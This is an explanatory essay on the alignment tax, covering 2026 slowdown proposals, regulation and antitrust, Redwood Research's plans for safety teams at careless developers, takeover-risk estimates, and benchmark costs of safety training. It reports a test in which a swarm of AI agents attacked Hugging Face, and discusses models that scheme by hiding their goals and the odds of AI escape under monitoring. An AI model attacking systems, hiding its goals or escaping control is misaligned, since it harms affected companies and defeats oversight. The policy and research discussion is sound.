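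In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Kokotajlo argued that a competitive scheme for aligning systems built with roughly current methods would have to deliberately create misaligned systems with goals of their own, and then find a way to align them. He later moderated this claim because the most advanced systems might not pursue goals in that way.

Supporters of a low tax can reply that a safe system only has to be good enough to do alignment research, so a limit on its capability defeats their case only if it falls below that level. Leike's point that performance taxes matter less for AI systems doing this research supports this reply. He also considered a case in which researchers needed to find only one solution that worked for all later systems. Suppose the computation to find it would cost $1 billion with an untaxed system, and humanity could raise $200 billion. A system that needed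 a hundred times as much computation would cost $100 billion, which is still affordable.

This reply addresses the financial cost of alignment better than the delay. Leike accepted that delay still matters, because if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which is a very difficult coordination problem. The reply also depends on the AI doing the research being honest. If it has a hidden goal, its results may be wrong in ways that nobody notices, however large the budget.

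Shlegeris still thinks cheap techniques matter, since a few people inside AI companies may be able to get them adopted. But he has become less enthusiastic about relying on those people, and now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. A low tax would help there too, because companies are much more likely to comply with a rule that costs them 0.1% than one that costs them 80%.

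## The case for making every developer pay by agreement or law

A company that skips alignment may still save some money or time, however small the alignment tax becomes. Supporters of agreements and laws want to remove that advantage. Leike thought a 10% performance tax might drive customers to a competitor. If every competitor's model carries the same 10% tax, customers can't avoid it by switching, and it becomes an ordinary part of doing business, as crash tests are for carmakers.

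The argument is strongest when safety requires delaying a release. A company that holds a model back for three months falls three months behind every rival that doesn't, but if they all wait, they keep their relative positions and gain three months for safety work. So a company might sensibly refuse to slow down alone and still support a rule that makes them all slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July 2026 statement in which staff at the leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman complained that they increasingly make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

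A promise to slow down if everyone else does is not enough. Anthropic made such a pledge earlier in 2026, and techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* argued that the company would never have to keep it, because one of its rivals would always refuse.

Partial compliance may also do little good. Even if nine developers in ten are careful, the tenth could cause a catastrophe by losing control of a very capable system. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei thinks a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, and he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. People who accept Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption will worry less about the tenth developer, as long as it starts with few resources.

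### The 2026 proposals to slow down

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but it did not commit the companies to anything. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

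Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. Now he believed that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted slower progress rather than a halt, and proposed three steps:

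- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as the testing non-profit METR, roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

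The evaluators matter to any later agreement, because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too.

By 30 November Amodei was asking for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for it, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly reports serious incidents. Waiting until release would miss the dangers of a model that the company uses only in-house.
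2. **Mandatory testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them, much as some banks have supervisors working alongside their staff.
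4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days at first, a company can't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, except for safety work. An agency can extend the period substantially.
5. **Capability thresholds.** The government can block a model above a certain level of capability if safety hasn't improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no numbers.

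The waiting period is a tax in time on each new generation of models, and it would apply to every frontier company. It slows the cycle in which the newest model helps to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group's median estimate is that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The model behind these estimates has very wide uncertainty, and it relies on the generous assumptions that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the estimates are roughly right, the agency's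 power to extend the wait matters more than the initial length.

The group also disagrees with Amodei about thresholds. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, while he prefers to block models whose safety has fallen behind. Inspectors can measure computing power fairly directly, but whether safety has kept pace with capability is a judgement that the company will dispute. But a cap becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with the same chips.

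Altman and Brockman proposed that developers limit how far superintelligent AI can exceed human abilities, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. They think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people can't understand it. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the test would be monitorability, or how well people can see what the model is doing.

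They want to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its models considerably more capable without changing their perplexity much, which is presumably why OpenAI would use other evaluations as well.

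The larger gap is enforcement, since Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman had suggested a possible enforcer in July, a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

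### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown would be far too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, and the United States doesn't have a lead over China nearly that long. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown along the lines of its Plan A. If negotiations fail and China's leadership seems determined to race, the group would fall back on Plan B, in which the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing the race and works to slow China down.

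Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both have a Plan A that involves an international agreement, but they use the letters differently. The AI Futures Project's letters mark the order in which it would try things. Greenblatt's letters describe situations with different amounts of political will, and he asks what people should do in each. They range from a strong international agreement in Plan A to Plan C, in which a willing company has little government help, and beyond it Plan D.

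The two sides mainly disagree about how long alignment will take. Amodei believes developers can make the risk very small with the right choices, and regards a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. His law might provide much of what developers need if an extra year or two is enough, but if the work takes a decade, no plausible waiting period will be long enough and only a deal with China would suffice. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than either side, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

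### Promises and laws

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that signed it can stop complying when the alignment tax rises, and no court will make it continue.

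The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train belongs in this group. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules also apply to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market.

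Illinois' SB 315 is also law, but it requires fairly little of developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Disclosure makes cutting corners more embarrassing, but it is a much smaller burden than holding back a model. Amodei argues in the same essay that the risks now justify an agency that could stop a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

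| Measure | Who would pay | Who would enforce it | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement | Nobody until governments act | Nobody yet | Every developer |
| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier | A US agency, with licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Smaller companies, and foreign developers beyond the reach of US law |
| OpenAI's movable ceiling | Developers that accept it | Not specified | Any developer that refuses |
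| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Developers in the countries that join | The governments that sign | Developers in countries that stay out |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Nobody with legal power | Every other developer |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models on the EU market | The European Commission | Developers that keep their models off that market |
| State transparency laws | Large developers, mostly through disclosure | State authorities | In California, companies with revenue below $500 million |

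Even binding rules can be weak in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's risk assessments but can't see how to write a requirement that would stop an unwilling company from complying only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. He also thinks companies have given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law that requires companies to submit reports also needs regulators with the expertise and authority to reject bad ones.

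### Protecting the companies already in front

Critics call Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Much of the cost of testing and evaluators is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If compliance costs $100 million a year, that is 0.5% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion a year, but 10% for a challenger that spends $1 billion.

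Amodei replies that the rules he supports spare small companies. In a post on X that The Code archived, he says Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and he advocates stricter testing for frontier models than for others. His reply addresses the worry about start-ups better than the worry about a challenger just reaching the frontier, which would face the full cost before it had the revenue to cover it. But exempting that challenger would leave out the kind of developer most likely to skimp on safety to catch up.

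Anthropic's conduct has also given critics some evidence. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. As techtrenches.dev describes it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei's November essay supports letting states go further than federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's defence that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas companies are proposing AI regulation in public to people who distrust them. The leaked draft makes that defence less convincing, though a safety rule can still be good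 if it serves a company's interests.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of the subscriptions. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, but competition discourages companies from making that sacrifice.

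*AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat these agreements as deals between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research would only partially cover them. Even a weak case could discourage companies from talking to each other.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A proposal on the legal site Lawfare would have Congress create a protection like the one for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Regulators could also state that they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety cooperation instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A law that binds every developer is simpler, because companies that obey the same law don't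 need an agreement with one another.

### Developers abroad and an unwilling government

A US statute can't stop a training run in China, so Amodei would slow Chinese developers by other means. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Tighter export controls would preserve the American lead, which companies could then use to work on safety. This applies the careful leader's strategy to a whole country, and it has the same weakness if the lead is short. It also makes a global agreement harder to win support for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which said that "a global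 AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

The Trump administration would have to enforce a federal law, and it doesn't want one. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Supporters of regulation can answer that states have already acted without him. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. But a president can veto a bill, and an agency whose leaders oppose a law may enforce it weakly. Amodei's speed limit had no bill or sponsor when he proposed it, and he thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help.

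## The case for planning around developers who spend little on safety

A careful leader may never appear, aligned systems may stay more expensive than unaligned ones, and a law that binds every developer may come too late. The remaining response is to expect some developers of dangerous systems to spend very little on safety, and to look for measures that would still help. People who favour this response would much rather one of the others succeeded, but they don't think anyone should count on that.

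In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, worries that too much safety planning focuses on a responsible developer with a substantial lead. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, he thinks at least some of the competing companies will probably have very little willingness to reduce the risk. He also thinks a few people could make such a company substantially safer, which is a reason to plan for this scenario.

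Safety techniques that add little expense or delay help whichever company is in front. A method that takes a research team three years to develop protects nobody if it requires a six-month pause and no company ever pauses.

### Four regimes

Shlegeris describes four regimes, which differ in how much care a developer is able and willing to take.

In the **safety case** regime, a developer is so careful that if every developer were equally careful, the total risk from AI would be minimal. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Shlegeris usually takes this regime to mean less than a 1% chance that the developer's AI systems escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model is trying pretty hard to defeat the safeguards. These limits are consistent if the chance that the model tries is at most one in five. He doubts that developers under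 competitive pressure will meet this standard.

The **rushed reasonable developer** shares these concerns but lacks the time, so it has to drop many precautions that it believes in.

The **rushed unreasonable developer** is unwilling to put much effort into safety and is also bad at it. This is worse than a small safety budget alone, because the developer may spend that budget on the wrong things or install a good safeguard incorrectly.

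In an **existential war**, the developer is fighting an enemy and considers defeat at least as bad as an AI takeover. For example, holding back a new AI system might leave a 60% chance of defeat, while using it might reduce that to 10% but add a 30% chance of takeover. A developer that considers the two outcomes equally bad should then use the system, because the total chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. Shlegeris says people should be much more aggressive in this situation, so advice for peacetime doesn't apply.

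Someone who writes about safety cases and someone who writes about rushed, unreasonable developers can disagree about the value of almost every technique even if they agree on how each one works, because they are advising different companies.

### Ten people in an indifferent company

Shlegeris's main example is a rushed unreasonable developer in which ten people are really worried about misaligned AI. The company talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment seriously, especially the possibility of scheming, in which a model hides its real goals until it can act on them. Like many start-ups, the company lets people who want to do something go ahead, so the ten have some freedom, but they have very little influence over anyone else. The company will keep them only as long as firing them is more trouble than letting them work.

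Safety-minded staff at such a developer have the same options as a responsible developer. They can gather concrete evidence of danger to make the company more willing to act, and they can install safeguards that make it less likely that an AI system escapes or causes other serious harm. They can also do alignment research to try to produce a model that they would be as comfortable as possible trusting with further work.

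The lack of influence limits what kind of safeguards they can use:

- **Cheap.** The team has a small budget for computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3% of the company's total.
- **Easy for colleagues.** If a safeguard makes someone else's work harder, the company will remove it. Anything that touches other teams' work will probably have to be very simple.

The team can still build complicated things, as long as nobody else has to deal with them. If engineers had to fill in a form before each training run, they would probably stop filling it in during the first busy week. A program that the team runs overnight on its own machines could be far more complicated and last for years. Shlegeris became more interested in methods of monitoring and containing untrusted models because a single team can often take on most of the complexity.

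Shlegeris also expects far more people who worry about catastrophe to work outside the company than inside it, at other developers and independent organisations. They can help the ten by writing software and running experiments that the ten lack the resources for, as long as the results are easy to bring into the company.

How outsiders should help depends on whether the careless company is ahead of its rivals. If it is the clear leader, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader could import over reducing the risks from their own systems. This is an odd thing to ask, since they would be giving their best safety work to the rival that is beating them. If the careless company is one of several at about the same level, its ten worried employees should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe, and researchers at the other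 companies can produce the work that benefits everyone.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, extended this way of thinking to governments. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimates the time available for safety work and the risk of AI takeover at each level of political will, from Plan A down to Plan E.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of the risk of AI takeover |
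|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead for safety work | 1–3 years | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company is willing to use up its lead | 2–9 months | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company has a little computing power | No lead reserved for safety | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody is working on the problem | None | 75% |

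In Plan D, which is close to the ten-people scenario, the team tries to get useful research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare for the company to hand further AI development over to those systems. Plan C also ends in a handover, which Greenblatt expects to be quick and possibly "janky". In Plan E there is so little dedicated effort that the priority is to create some political will.

Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal. One reason to care about Plan D in particular is that, if his figures are right, going from almost no effort (Plan E) to a small one (Plan D) helps by 30 percentage points, nearly as much as the 38 points gained by going from Plan D to a ten-year international slowdown (Plan A). This comparison somewhat overstates the small team's effect, since a company that tolerates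 such a team is probably safer in other ways too.

These estimates are impressions, and they have changed. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Greenblatt later put Plan A at about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%, which reduces the benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A from 38 percentage points to 26. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough plan by Greenblatt and a co-author for a responsible company with a lead of 1–12 months, their 2026 version of Plan C. They think misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. Such a high risk under Plan C is hard to reconcile with 45% for Plan D, which involves far less effort, so the estimates may not be fully consistent.

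The best case for preparing for low safety spending comes from people who are trying to avoid it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that his team at the AI Futures Project gives something like its own Plan A, the slowdown agreed with China, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and the risk in every other world is 45%, Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D. Plan A worlds then contribute 1.5 percentage points to the total risk, and the others contribute 40.5. This calculation combines different people's estimates and treats some fairly good worlds as bad ones, but even with more optimistic assumptions, most of the risk comes from worlds in which nobody has agreed to spend much on safety.

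### A strong technique or a cheap one

That calculation shows where the danger is, but researchers also need to know where their work would reduce it most. Suppose a researcher can develop one of two techniques, both equally likely to succeed. The numbers here are invented. The costly technique reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points wherever developers adopt it, but they adopt it in only 15% of possible worlds. The cheap one reduces the risk by 3 points, and developers adopt it in 70% of worlds. Multiplying the reduction by the chance of adoption gives an expected reduction of 1.5 points for the costly technique and 2.1 points for the cheap one.

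The cheap technique ranks higher even though it is less than a third as effective. But its advantage is small, and fairly modest changes to the assumptions reverse the ranking.

| Assumptions | Costly technique | Cheap technique |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 × 15% = 1.5 | 3 × 70% = 2.1 |
| Developers adopt the costly technique in 25% of worlds | 10 × 25% = 2.5 | 2.1 |
| The costly technique reduces risk by 20 points | 20 × 15% = 3.0 | 2.1 |
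| Developers adopt the cheap technique in 40% of worlds | 1.5 | 3 × 40% = 1.2 |

The costly technique is the better choice if developers adopt it in more than 21% of worlds, if it reduces the risk by more than 14 points, or if developers adopt the cheap technique in fewer than half of all worlds. A researcher therefore can't choose between the two just by observing that most developers will spend little on safety. One commenter on Shlegeris's post made this point, saying that alignment plans vary hugely in how useful they could be, so the best plan may be one that helps in only a minority of futures.

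Based on Greenblatt's figures, there may be a limit on how much the costly technique can help. If the remaining risk in a Plan A world is 7%, no technique can reduce it by 10 points. The worlds where developers can do the most expensive safety work may also have the least risk left to remove. His newer figure of 19% leaves more room, so this argument is weaker than it was in 2025.

The comparison also changes as people act on it. If a hundred researchers are already working on cheap techniques and nobody on the costly one, the next researcher may do more good on the costly one, because the easy discoveries about cheap techniques have already been made. Shlegeris's claim was about the margin, where he wanted somewhat more attention for pessimistic scenarios because they were getting so little.

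### Objections from people inside the companies

People who work on safety at AI companies thought *Ten people on the inside* was too optimistic. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said that almost nothing useful can be done without affecting other people's work. In his experience, a large company's systems are more complicated than outsiders realise, and even getting information requires bothering other people. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers tend to move on once something barely works, and that anyone who wants to change it later must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

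Shah allowed one likely exception, checking afterward what the company's models had done internally. He thought this would make some work harder, but probably not by much, especially if the company also learned something it wanted to know from the checks. Other participants replied that Google's systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten people would mostly be working on models the company uses itself.

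If Shah is right, the example's 70% adoption rate for the cheap technique is too high. Some techniques that their inventors consider cheap would not be adopted because they make hundreds of engineers wait a few seconds longer, or because somebody has to maintain them. If adoption fell below 50%, the costly technique would be the better choice. A measure that needs little money or computing power can still inconvenience other people, and the ten are in a very weak position to ask them to put up with it.

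The commenters also disagreed about the 3% of computing power. A team of ten in a company of a thousand researchers makes up 1% of the staff, but one participant had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher because some of the team's requests would be so obviously reasonable that the company would grant them. Shah suggested 0.3%, because safety teams usually need less computing power than the teams making models more capable, and the company will think their work is less useful.

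Another commenter thought 3% might be more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, because the promised fifth covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company had 100 units then and has 1,000 now, a fifth of the old total is 20 units, while 3% of the new one is 30. A company that takes little interest in misalignment is unlikely to commit that much. Shah didn't think this point was decisive, because he believed people could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

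The ten safety staff might also lose their access. A company worried about leaks could restrict information so tightly that a safety team can't see what other teams are doing. If AI systems take over most of the research, a small trusted group could continue the important work without telling anyone else. Management might also conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them.

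Even with good access, ten randomly chosen safety researchers might achieve little. Shlegeris's supporters accepted that some of the ten would need drive and political skill of a kind unusual among AI safety workers. The scenario also depends on the ten staying. Several safety researchers had publicly criticised OpenAI when they left, and commenters asked whether the argument meant fewer researchers should leave. One participant who advises such people usually tells them to stay if the company has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He thought this didn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to install sensible safeguards.

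Ten people could still be useful despite these objections, but the group's size seems to matter less than whether anyone with authority protects it. That protection is a form of political will, so the difference between Plan D and Plan E may depend on a few managers as much as on the quality of the techniques.

### When developers don't trade usefulness for safety

By mid-2026 Shlegeris had found a more basic problem with the case for cheap techniques. It relies on the safety-usefulness trade-off model, which fits only some developers. He explains which ones in a post for Redwood Research.

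The model works for the rushed reasonable developer. It can also work for a company that cares much less about safety, if people who understand the risk decide how to use the concessions they win. Suppose valuable employees threaten to quit, and management agrees to measures that slow the company by up to 2%. If the employees choose the measures, they will pick whatever they think reduces the risk most within that limit. They can also check that management keeps its word, because they work there. Better techniques then let the employees reduce the risk further with the same concession, and the concession may grow if more employees join in.

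A company may adopt safety measures to satisfy people whose beliefs differ from its own, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. It then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them while slowing it down the least, even if that does little for safety. Suppose one measure slows the company by 1% and reduces the risk by 3 points, but outsiders can't easily understand or check it. Another slows the company by 2% and reduces the risk by half a point, but produces an impressive public report. A company that wants to calm its critics may well choose the second measure, which slows it twice as much for a sixth of the risk reduction. A researcher who reduced the slowdown from the first measure even further would not have changed that choice.

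Outside risk assessors can cause a similar distortion without anyone acting in bad faith. Their arguments have to seem reasonable to their audience, so they concentrate on the parts of the problem that they can justify, and the company follows their lead. Legislators who require particular safeguards have to choose them in advance and get them past the companies' lobbyists, and they prefer safeguards that an inspector can verify.

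A law could avoid this by limiting the risk itself and letting each company choose how to stay within the limit. Shlegeris doesn't expect such a law to work. He thinks companies will impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and he can't imagine the main political argument being about which of those to allow, because a government that believed the figures would do something far more drastic. If the law did set a limit and a company claimed to meet it, he would almost certainly think the company's risk assessment was wrong.

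Cost still matters in these cases, but it is only one factor in whether a company will agree to a safety measure. Shlegeris suggests asking how politically feasible the measure is, which also depends on whether people can understand it, who happens to like it and how easy it is to verify. An expensive measure can be easier to get adopted than a cheap one if it is simple to explain and the public wants it. He also suggests making companies more eager to reduce the risk, or at least to be seen reducing it, and then steering that eagerness towards measures that work.

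He expects both kinds of situation to occur while companies are developing dangerous AI, and he still tells researchers to avoid incredibly inconvenient techniques. How inconvenient a technique is gives a good indication of whether ten sincere people can implement it, but a much poorer one of what a company will do when questioned by a senator.

### Pushing for larger sacrifices

Shlegeris puts more weight on larger sacrifices. He also worries that thinking from the companies' point of view has biased him towards looking for the best uses of weak influence instead of asking how to change their behaviour on a large scale.

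Misalignment also once seemed to him to need some brilliant new insight. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* quotes him saying that he could now list about 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. Over the same period he became much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies would find the time or appetite to adopt. The post also cites ratings by SaferAI, in which the best company scores 35% and a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%.

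The post's author, who runs a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers, objects that Greenblatt's plans treat political will as fixed when people can change it. Greenblatt's own figures give this objection some support. Moving one world from Plan D to Plan A reduces the risk there by 38 points on his 2025 estimates, or by 26 on the newer ones. The cheap technique in the invented example reduced risk by 2.1 points. A campaign would match that by raising the chance of such a move by about 6 percentage points on the older figures, or about 8 on the newer ones. A campaign that moved a company only from Plan D to Plan C would also reduce the risk.

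A campaign may struggle to gain six or eight points. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI. The same post cites a study of long doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods of persuasion that researchers have measured. Ten minutes of conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The post therefore recommends repeating the message many times, and points out that US work on AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Campaigners might achieve much more with more people, but someone who expects powerful AI within two or three years can reasonably doubt that they will do so in time.

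Safety techniques that need little time or computing power have a serious limit. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, just as nobody can build a safe car without paying for seat belts. He expects the work to take more than a year, with several halts to reassess or start again. A team with 3% of the computing power can't impose even one halt. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a Plan D company that keeps training stronger systems and whose safety team can't stop it. The team might have to wait for those stronger, more dangerous systems before it could finish the basic research needed for a safe handover.

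The ten could make larger sacrifices more likely by studying the company's newest models and gathering evidence that would alarm its leaders. But one commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that a very irresponsible company might stop them from publishing the evidence, or from doing the research at all. The same company might not believe research done by others.

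## How much alignment measures cost in practice

Each of the four responses depends on the size of the alignment tax, and researchers have measured parts of it. Most of their work measures Leike's performance tax, because a team can give a model the same test before and after safety training and compare the scores. Development costs and delays may be the larger part of the tax, but only a few rough figures exist for them.

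### Benchmark losses in the first assistants

In an early measurement at Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues compared models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). Their only alignment technique was to put a prompt before each task, containing 4,600 words of invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

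On two sets of Python programming problems, the small models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it, so their alignment tax was negative. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, but changes to the question format affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues concluded that a prompt imposes little alignment tax on large models, but cautioned that more intensive techniques might still reduce performance.

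A long prompt uses computing power and takes up part of the limited text a model can consider at once. Training a model to behave as if it had read the prompt avoided this but made the answers slightly worse. Human judges chose the model with the real prompt over the trained one about 53% of the time.

Training on human feedback is a stronger intervention, and it reduced performance more clearly. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the trained model scored lower than GPT-3 on several public language tests, and calls this drop an alignment tax.

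OpenAI recovered much of the loss, with gains on every test, by mixing in more training on ordinary text like the text GPT-3 had learned from. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, the new model overtook GPT-3. It still trailed on translation and two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model. That made the answers considerably worse by the measure the training was meant to improve, and the DROP and SQuADv2 scores never fully recovered.

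Most customers would barely have noticed these losses. About 57% of their use of OpenAI's models was open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% was question answering and classification. In direct comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Most customers got a better product, though those who needed machine translation got a worse one.

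*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, which also found that training on human feedback made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging versions of the model from before and after the training worked best as a remedy, though a slight loss remained.

### Safety training on reasoning models

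The largest measured losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests followed by refusals. They used two kinds of example. Direct refusals had a short, fixed piece of reasoning, while examples from the SafeChain dataset had long reasoning.

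The table shows the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

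Direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they also removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the model's correct answers fell from 12 to 4. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by only 7 points on average, but the model still answered about three in ten harmful questions.

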